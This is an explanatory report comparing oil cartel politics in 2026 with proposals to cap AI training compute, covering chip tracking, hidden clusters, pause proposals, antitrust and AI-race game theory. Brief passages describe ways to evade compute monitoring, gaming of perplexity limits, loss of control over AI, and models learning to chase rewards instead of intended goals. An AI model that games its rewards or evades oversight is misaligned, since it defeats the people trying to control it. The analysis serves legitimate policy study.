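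One difficulty with the retaliation argument is that the blockade delayed the UAE's gains from leaving as well as its punishment. The UAE's output had fallen by 45 percent in March, so freedom from a quota was worth nothing that month. If gains and punishment both begin when the strait reopens, a member has no special reason to leave while the strait is closed.

The argument works better if the UAE expected to get its oil out before its neighbours did, and it had reason to. A pipeline already carried some of its crude to Fujairah, outside the strait, and it was building another, due in 2027, with a capacity of 1.5 million barrels a day. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* reports that the country was producing above pre-war levels from June. According to OPEC's secondary sources, it pumped 3.917 million barrels a day in September, 470,000 more than its quota would have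 been, which is worth about $1.4 billion a month at $100 a barrel. The other Gulf members of OPEC+, except Oman, were still below their quotas and had nothing to retaliate with.

Even so, leaving may not have made this possible. Richard Bronze of the consultancy Energy Aspects, quoted by MarineLink, mostly credited the UAE's willingness to take shipping risks before others would. Saudi Arabia also had not punished earlier departures. Qatar, Ecuador and Angola all left between 2019 and 2024 without a price war, though they produced much less than the UAE.

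Politics explains the timing at least as well. In late 2025 Saudi Arabia and the UAE backed opposing forces in Yemen, and Saudi aircraft struck Emirati equipment at the port of Mukalla. The two then disagreed over how to end the war with Iran, which had attacked the UAE heavily. Cook thinks the rift gave the UAE its opportunity to leave, but doubts it would have done so without expecting to profit. Halabi and colleagues report that the UAE was also considering suspending its membership of the Arab League and leaving the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Since neither body sets oil quotas, this suggests the UAE is retreating more widely from institutions its neighbours dominate.

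The two accounts mostly agree. The UAE wanted to leave because of the quota dispute, and Neil Quilliam of Chatham House told The National that the exit was always more a matter of "timing than intent". There is good evidence that the blockade made the exit harmless to the market. It is plausible that the UAE left because Saudi Arabia could not retaliate, but this rests on inference. The UAE also had less reason to fear retaliation than the peacetime table implies, because it promised to add oil gradually and in line with demand, in a statement printed in full in Gulf Today's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC* (2026).

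The UAE's exit is also evidence on whether OPEC restrains anyone besides Saudi Arabia. Before the war, the UAE pumped close to its quota. After leaving, under much worse conditions, it pumped 15 percent more than in February by OPEC's figures, and the International Energy Agency's estimate for September was even higher, at 4.4 million barrels a day. The state oil company disputes the data but hasn't offered its own. If either estimate is roughly right, the quota had been holding back several hundred thousand barrels a day, which is hard to reconcile with the view that OPEC is only a club. However, high wartime prices could also explain the increase, and the evidence comes from a single country.

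### Iraq and the capacity review

Iraq wanted OPEC+ to recognise a capacity of about 6 million barrels a day, instead of the 4.9 million that the consultants had assigned it. Its deputy prime minister for energy, Mohsen al-Mandalawi, said Iraq was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million. Granting that would either add almost 1.5 million barrels a day to the market or take them from the other members' quotas.

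All the ministers met on 29 November 2026. They endorsed the capacity assessments as the reference for 2027 baselines, but let countries that objected keep talking to the consultants until the end of March, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The decision on output was put off until June, and one delegate told reporters that the existing targets would in effect continue through the first quarter.

The next day, The Korea Times' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership amid capacity clash, sources say* (2026) cited a senior Iraqi official as saying that Saudi Arabia had rejected the request in a call before the ministers met, and that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership. Iraq's oil ministry denied that it planned to do so and that the two countries had quarrelled. In Mint's *Saudi minister says OPEC not 'breaking up'*, the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman,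 said that a country about to leave would probably not have been the first to ask for more time.

The estimates support the prince's point. With the same assumed price response as before, and no retaliation, leaving would raise Iraq's oil revenue by about 6 percent if the consultants are right about its capacity, and by about 15 percent if it can really produce 5.9 million barrels a day. The equivalent figure for the UAE was 23 percent. Iraq is also more exposed to a price war. Oil provides about 90 percent of its state revenue, and 93 to 95 percent of its oil exports normally pass through Hormuz, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil capacity review*. Iraq had already threatened to leave earlier in the year and backed down. The threat looks like a bargaining move, but Iraq needs money so badly that it might still leave if the bargaining fails.

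Prince Abdulaziz defended the delay, saying it would be "childish" to sign an agreement without knowing whether members could carry it out. This is reasonable while the war lasts, but the delay also postponed the argument until a time when it will be harder to settle. The International Energy Agency expected Gulf producers to add 5.3 million barrels a day in 2027 and world supply to exceed demand by about 3.8 million, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus*.

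In November 2026, most members were pumping nearly all they could, so few could gain much by defecting. If the forecast is right, many of them will have idle wells, falling prices and war-damaged budgets by the time they meet in June. Staiger and Wolak's work on spare capacity and Bernhardt and Rastad's on revenue both suggest that the temptation to defect would then be strong. OPEC+ would have to hold back millions of barrels a day while Iraq's share remained unsettled and the UAE, which used to make some of the deepest cuts, sold as much as it liked.

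## Proposed limits on AI training compute

No agreement yet limits the computing power that companies or governments may use to train AI models. Researchers have drafted treaties that would do so, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began proposing common limits. These proposals share the basic problem of a commodity agreement, because a developer that limits its computing power while its rivals do not may fall behind them.

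### What a compute limit would count

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well at a task such as predicting text. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most language models need roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 FLOP.

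Inspectors could reach the same figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average half that speed, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

Governments can count AI chips, though they can't see the calculations run on them. The chips are expensive, specialised and hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a single company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2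 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but traced only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings.

### Treaty proposals and their ceilings

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades.

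Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their peak speed, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

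People could keep using existing models, including some that took more compute to train than the new ceiling would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They would also restrict some research, since better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute.

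Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four set a ceiling. Besides the one by Scher and colleagues, these are the 2025 proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Licences or monitoring above (FLOP) | Maximum speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
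| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The highest ceilings would hardly restrain some leading developers today. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A ceiling of 10^27 would have allowed more than ten times the compute those models used, much as OPEC+ quotas that year allowed Gulf states more oil than they could export. Other rules in these proposals might restrain developers more. For example, at Miotti and colleagues' maximum computing speed, a run would take over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

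A lower ceiling restrains developers more but is harder to enforce, because a smaller hidden cluster can exceed it. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s, again running at half speed, would take to reach each ceiling.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | 634 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
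| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can spot. The cooling for 1,000 looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 or more, but can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A 10^27 ceiling could therefore hold against all but the largest concealed sites, while a site too small for satellites to recognise could break a 10^24 ceiling in about three weeks.

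The satellite estimate is based on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, because they think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more permissive plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Semafor describes it as a call for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. The pause would come only in the mid-2030s, after years of rapid growth under joint monitoring, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). By then models would match human geniuses, and researchers would use the pause to work on making them safe before the two countries deployed millions of them.

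Plan A would track 98.5 percent of chips. The untracked 1.5 percent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips. One owner who gathered them all could exceed even the highest ceiling on training compute within three months.

Neither government has accepted any of these plans. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not.

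### What the companies proposed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The developers would also have to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

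The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, because competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the game economists also use to describe cartels.

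On 22 November, Pachocki proposed more specifically that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better, as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. He proposed measuring the limits partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower value of either means a better model.

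OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November. They suggested that the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

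One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it also improves when developers find better algorithms. A researcher at the AI evaluator METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred it for this reason. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, objected that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model earns rewards for solving problems.

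In the figures that IT之家 reported from his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it while allowing the more capable o3. A limit on total training compute would count reinforcement learning but not better algorithms. Developers could get around either limit by improving what it doesn't cover, and using both would make this harder.

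Kaplan expects developers to work around a limit on pretraining, much as Texas well owners worked around their quotas. They would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. Instead of a limit, he favors combining tests of finished models with outside auditors and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor.

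Developers could also make a capable model's perplexity misleadingly high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, still support a perplexity limit if an independent body judges compliance.

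OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Outsiders have little way to check such a delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, though the company also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

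By early December 2026, the companies had published some training data and voiced support for common limits, but had not agreed on a limit, an inspector or a penalty. Amodei doubted that voluntary measures would be enough and called for a federal law.

### Antitrust law

American competition law may bar the companies from agreeing on any limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually find an agreement to restrict output illegal without considering its purpose. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

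A safety defence might fail even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

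The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a formal commitment, the risk is high. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Commitments, inspections and penalties help a pause to last, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists. Illegal cartels have the same problem, because the sales records they need for compensation can also be used as evidence against them.

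The antitrust law that protects joint research excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover an agreement among companies to limit training compute. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress amend the law to allow temporary restrictions tied to specific dangers. Congress could also impose a limit itself, as Texas did for oil, and companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring.

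Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement. They say the agreement took shape mainly on 12 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Amodei published an essay that day calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone and object only to collective restraint (Huamani, 2026).

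The case seems weak if it rests only on public statements, since the companies had not set a limit. It may still discourage them from setting one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said work could begin without a waiver.

### Compute ceilings and commodity quotas

Unlike an oil quota, which limits how much a member produces in a given period, the treaty ceilings limit the size of a single training run, and a developer may carry out any number of smaller runs. Every member has the same ceiling, which avoids disputes over shares like the one OPEC+ had with Iraq. Equal ceilings can still burden some members more than others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their plan.

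Spare capacity is cheaper to keep in AI than in oil. An oil producer that complies with its quota earns nothing from idle wells, but an AI developer can use its chips to run existing models for customers. The developer could also use the same chips to start a forbidden training run at short notice. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their supply chain, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but chose to keep them so that people could continue using AI.

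Members can stockpile training methods as well as hardware. If a limit stops developers from using better methods but not from discovering them, the unused methods build up into what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A developer that broke the limit could apply them all at once, and rivals could steal them in the meantime. Any number of developers can use the same method or copy the same model, whereas stored oil can be burned only once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training algorithms too.

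A compute agreement could start with fewer members than OPEC+, which had 18 members with quotas in early 2026. The governing council proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China. An agreement among American companies would need about five members, since International Business Times lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit as the rivals OpenAI would have to persuade. But that group would leave out China, and *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the newspaper China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global.

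Outsiders threaten both oil cartels and limits on AI training. A cartel's high price gives them an incentive to produce more, while a pause in AI gives them time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. However, a coalition that controlled the chip supply could refuse to sell to outsiders, whereas OPEC had no way to keep drilling equipment from American shale companies.

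### Who would benefit

A cartel's members profit from the higher prices their customers pay. A compute limit is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including countries and companies that never comply. Outsiders would therefore share the main benefit without limiting their own compute, and a member that doubted the danger would have little reason to stay in the agreement.

Critics argue that limits on AI would benefit AI companies financially. *OPEC for Tokens?*, by divergentcompute, compares government pre-release reviews of new AI models to oil quotas. It argues that such reviews would delay better and cheaper models, which would support the price of existing models and protect the money invested in data centres. The argument applies even more directly to a training ceiling, which could prevent better models from being built at all.

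Amodei has responded to similar criticism by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting companies that spend little on training, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Such exemptions would help small companies compete below the ceiling, but would not let a newcomer overtake the leaders by training a larger model. The leaders would also save the cost of their next, larger run.

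Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day its training delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not reflect how investors judged the delay.

If a limit did raise the companies' profits, it would strengthen the antitrust case against them. It would also give them a reason to keep the limit even if they stopped believing in the danger.

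## When rivals would keep a compute limit

The grim trigger and the folk theorem fit a limit on training compute less well than they fit an oil quota, because both rely on later rounds in which cheating can be punished. An oil producer that catches a partner cheating can punish it the following month, but a country whose rival secretly trains a far more capable AI may never get the chance, because the breach could permanently settle which of them is stronger.

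### When one breach can end the game

In the two-producer market with δ = 0.9, defecting from quotas of 6 gains 9 and costs 72 in future profits, so the agreement looks very secure. Now suppose a defection also has a chance w of driving the partner out of the market for good. The winner would then earn 144 a round instead of 72, which is worth an extra 648 today. Compliance pays only if

9 + 648w ≤ 72(1 − w), which means w ≤ 0.0875.

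A 9 percent chance of permanent victory is therefore enough to break an agreement whose punishment was eight times the gain from cheating.

The risk that cheating will end the game in disaster for everyone can also deter it. At δ = 0.5, quotas of 6 narrowly fail, because a defector gains 9 immediately and loses only 8 in future profits. Suppose defection also has a chance r of ruining both producers, in which case the defector loses all its future profits, worth 72. Compliance is then worthwhile if 9 ≤ 8(1 − r) + 72r, so a 1.6 percent chance of ruin is enough to sustain the agreement.

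Terminal payoffs, which players receive only when the game ends, can change what kind of game it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers each earn 2 a round if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe, so without the risk of disaster both would be better off unsafe. Over the whole race, two safe developers can expect 59 each, while two unsafe ones can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent, even though being unsafe earns more in every round.

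### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, weigh the two kinds of terminal payoff against each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

In the basic model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between restraint, which means developing AI at a normal pace, and racing, which means accelerating by giving less priority to safety. One country will develop AGI first and receive a payoff A, and the other will receive a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either races, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives,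 whichever country develops it. This harm covers loss of control over the AI, its misuse to make weapons, and war between great powers.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of shared cost.

| Outcome for the country | Formula | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
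| It restrains, its rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |
| Both race | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 | 40 |

Racing raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 16 with these numbers. Against a restrained rival, racing also brings on the shared cost. Racing is therefore the better choice in every case if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

At c = 10 the condition holds, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 20 it fails, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium because racing alone would lower a country's payoff from 60 to 56.

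Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however high c is. If the rival is already racing, both countries will suffer the shared loss c anyway, so a country gains 16 by racing too and adds no danger. Restraint therefore requires some confidence that the rival will also restrain. If a country puts that probability at q, restraint is at least as good as racing when qc is at least 16. This requires 80 percent confidence at c = 20 but only 16 percent at c = 100.

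The result assumes that c is a fixed cost and that one racer is enough to cause all of it. If a second racer added more than 16 to the cost, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those they would like to relax, along with the assumption that both countries agree about the dangers. A government that thinks c is close to zero will race whatever its rival believes.

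### A race with many rounds

In each round of the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it does not arrive, the countries collect interim payoffs, such as revenue from less advanced AI, and choose again whether to race or restrain. Each receives C if both restrain and D if both race. If only one races, it receives F and its rival receives E.

If each country picks one policy and keeps it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

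((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With equal interim payoffs, the right-hand side is zero and the test is the same as in the single-round game, so repetition alone does not give a country more reason to keep the limit. At c = 10, each country still prefers to race.

Punishment changes this. If both countries use a grim trigger, mutual restraint holds when

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

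If the interim payoffs are equal, this reduces to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). A country that breaks the agreement has an advantage over its rival for only one round, and the advantage matters only if AGI arrives in that round, which has probability 1 − p. But the breach starts a race that lasts until AGI arrives, so the country is certain to incur c. With c = 10 and the other numbers as before, a country keeps the agreement only if 10 > 16(1 − p), or p > 0.375.

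In this version, a round lasts as long as the rival takes to notice a breach and react. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment and is two years away on average. If the rival reacts within six months, p is about 0.78 and restraint holds easily. If the rival takes two years, p is about 0.37 and restraint narrowly fails.

A higher p does not always help, because racing may also bring in revenue before AGI arrives. More capable models attract more customers, so suppose a country earns 1 more in each round it races, whatever its rival does. With c = 10, restraint now holds only when p is between about 0.42 and 0.89. It fails if AGI is likely to arrive sooner, because the temptation to get ahead is too strong, and if AGI is likely to take longer, because the lost revenue adds up to more than the danger avoided.

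Farrell and Maskin's objection about cartels also applies to this punishment. If a breach does not produce AGI at once, both countries would gain by forgiving it, since returning to restraint would spare each of them the cost of 10. But if they expect forgiveness, a breach risks the shared cost for only one round, so it is again worthwhile if 16 exceeds c. At c = 10, restraint therefore holds only if the countries would really keep racing after a breach, at great danger to themselves.

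### Chips that verify or enforce the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how far special hardware could make an agreement stable. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could report what the chip had computed or block computations that the agreement forbids.

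In their model, two powers have already signed an agreement, and each can break it secretly. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. If the agreement collapses, the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability d. Otherwise, the power that cheated first wins with probability w. Neither power gains by cheating if

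U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

If U is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, for example, the agreement is stable as long as the cheat's chance of winning, w, is below 74 percent. If the other side discovers cheating immediately, w should be close to 50 percent. Imperfect hardware is therefore enough, as long as it exposes cheating before the cheat builds a large lead.

The result is sensitive to how much the powers want to win. If U is 2, w must be below 56 percent, which leaves little time for detection. A higher risk of catastrophe can make up for this, and cooperation is stable at any w once d exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is 33 percent for U = 1.5 and 50 percent for U = 2. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality.) They loosely base their value for d on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad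 as human extinction. Their value for U is a judgement about how much states want to dominate others.

A state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, cheating becomes less risky, and the limit on w falls from 74 to 61 percent.

If chips only report violations, both sides keep hardware that they could immediately turn to forbidden training, so a single discovered breach could set off a sudden race. Chips that block violations would prevent most breaches, but a state that found a flaw in the hardware could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips were still restricted. That would raise w, perhaps by a lot, so better enforcement could make the rare successful breach more tempting.

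Getting the leading power to sign a limit is harder than keeping an equal partner in one. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The laggard could make up the difference with concessions.

### Sharing technology with a laggard

Sometimes the leader is willing to pause but the laggard is not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this "subversion". The leader fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake the leader.

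*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a race between two states in which the leader offers the laggard some of its technology if the laggard stops its own research. Both states accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI, and any new discovery might turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the agreement, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

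Under the agreement, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting. But if ordinary AI is fairly valuable and winning matters a great deal, the agreement works only when the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and won't share. When they made losing the race a quarter as bad, the leader would not share at any gap.

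Paying a laggard not to do research can work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader only pays, the gap grows until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard that foresees this will resume research before it happens, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even earlier. The agreement can unravel backward from that point, like cooperation in a game with a known last round. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again.

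The agreement can sometimes survive even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research. A laggard that already receives free technology may not think a small chance of winning is worth the cost and the risk of accidents. This is less reliable when transformative AI is close, which is also when a breach would matter most.

Stafford and Trager's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a plain ban on spreading weapons. Other states objected that they would get nothing in return, so the final text included a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and alliances and security guarantees helped keep the number low, as did the treaty. Some studies that Stafford and Trager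 cite found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty made seeking weapons less likely.

This kind of sharing agreement restrains only the laggard. The leader keeps working towards the technology that a compute limit is meant to delay, so sharing could help persuade a laggard to accept a common limit but could not replace that limit.

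### Does going over the limit pay?

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether rivals that fear AI would still want to cheat on a compute limit. One view is that each side can always gain some power by slightly exceeding any cap. On this view, if both sides believe AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower cap but have the same reason to exceed it.

Suppose each of two rival countries gains 2 for every unit of its own AI capability, plus 1 for every unit by which it leads the other, and loses 1 for every unit by which it trails. The danger lowers each country's payoff by the square of the highest capability either has reached. The best equal cap is 1 unit, which gives each a payoff of 1. But a country that secretly goes to 1.5 gets 1.25, and its rival drops to −0.75. If the danger doubles, the best cap falls to 0.5, and a country can still raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.625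 by going to 0.75.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the opposite conclusion. They start from the same assumptions as the argument for racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states mainly want to survive. A project to build it could provoke a rival to attack, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give whoever does control it enough power to overthrow their own government. A state that trusts its rival not to start such a project therefore has no reason to start one itself. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same two equilibria as RAND's model at c = 20. They add that verification can be far from perfect, because the worse a race would be, the less confidence each side needs in the other's restraint.

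Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a 50 percent chance of human extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Counting extinction as zero, rushing is then worthwhile only if you value a world led by your country more than 1.8 times as much as one that neither country dominates.

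The two sides differ mainly over whether a breach can be small. In the example with the cap, a country can add a little capability and a little danger. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, a state either has a superintelligence project or does not, so any breach brings the full danger. If any breach of the cap also reduced the cheater's payoff by a fixed amount greater than 0.25, a country would not gain by cheating in the example either. Roussel and colleagues attribute the trust dilemma in their model partly to allowing states only to pause or race, whereas earlier work let them choose any level of safety.

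The model also allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for the winner and everyone else. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with the model's lower setting for technological uncertainty, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if catastrophe is worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the difference between victory and defeat. Above about 8.9 times that difference, each state would pause even if its rival raced, and between the two thresholds the outcome depends on trust.

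A compute ceiling can be exceeded by any amount, so the first view better describes small breaches. A training run 10 percent above a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one at the ceiling, so fear of catastrophe will not prevent it. Such a run would also bring little advantage, and the prospect that discovery would end the agreement could deter it. Katzke and Futerman's argument better fits a full-scale attempt at superintelligence, though only for a government that takes the danger seriously and does not value dominance for its own sake. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doubts the second condition, arguing that a common danger does not settle which country keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or how the two countries divide the gains.

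Rivals facing a continuous choice can still show restraint if they can see and respond to each other's moves. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk a disaster while the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, and at high levels racing no longer is. A firm that pulls ahead gains only a temporary lead, because its rival speeds up to catch it. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, the lead lasts longer and restraint is harder to sustain.

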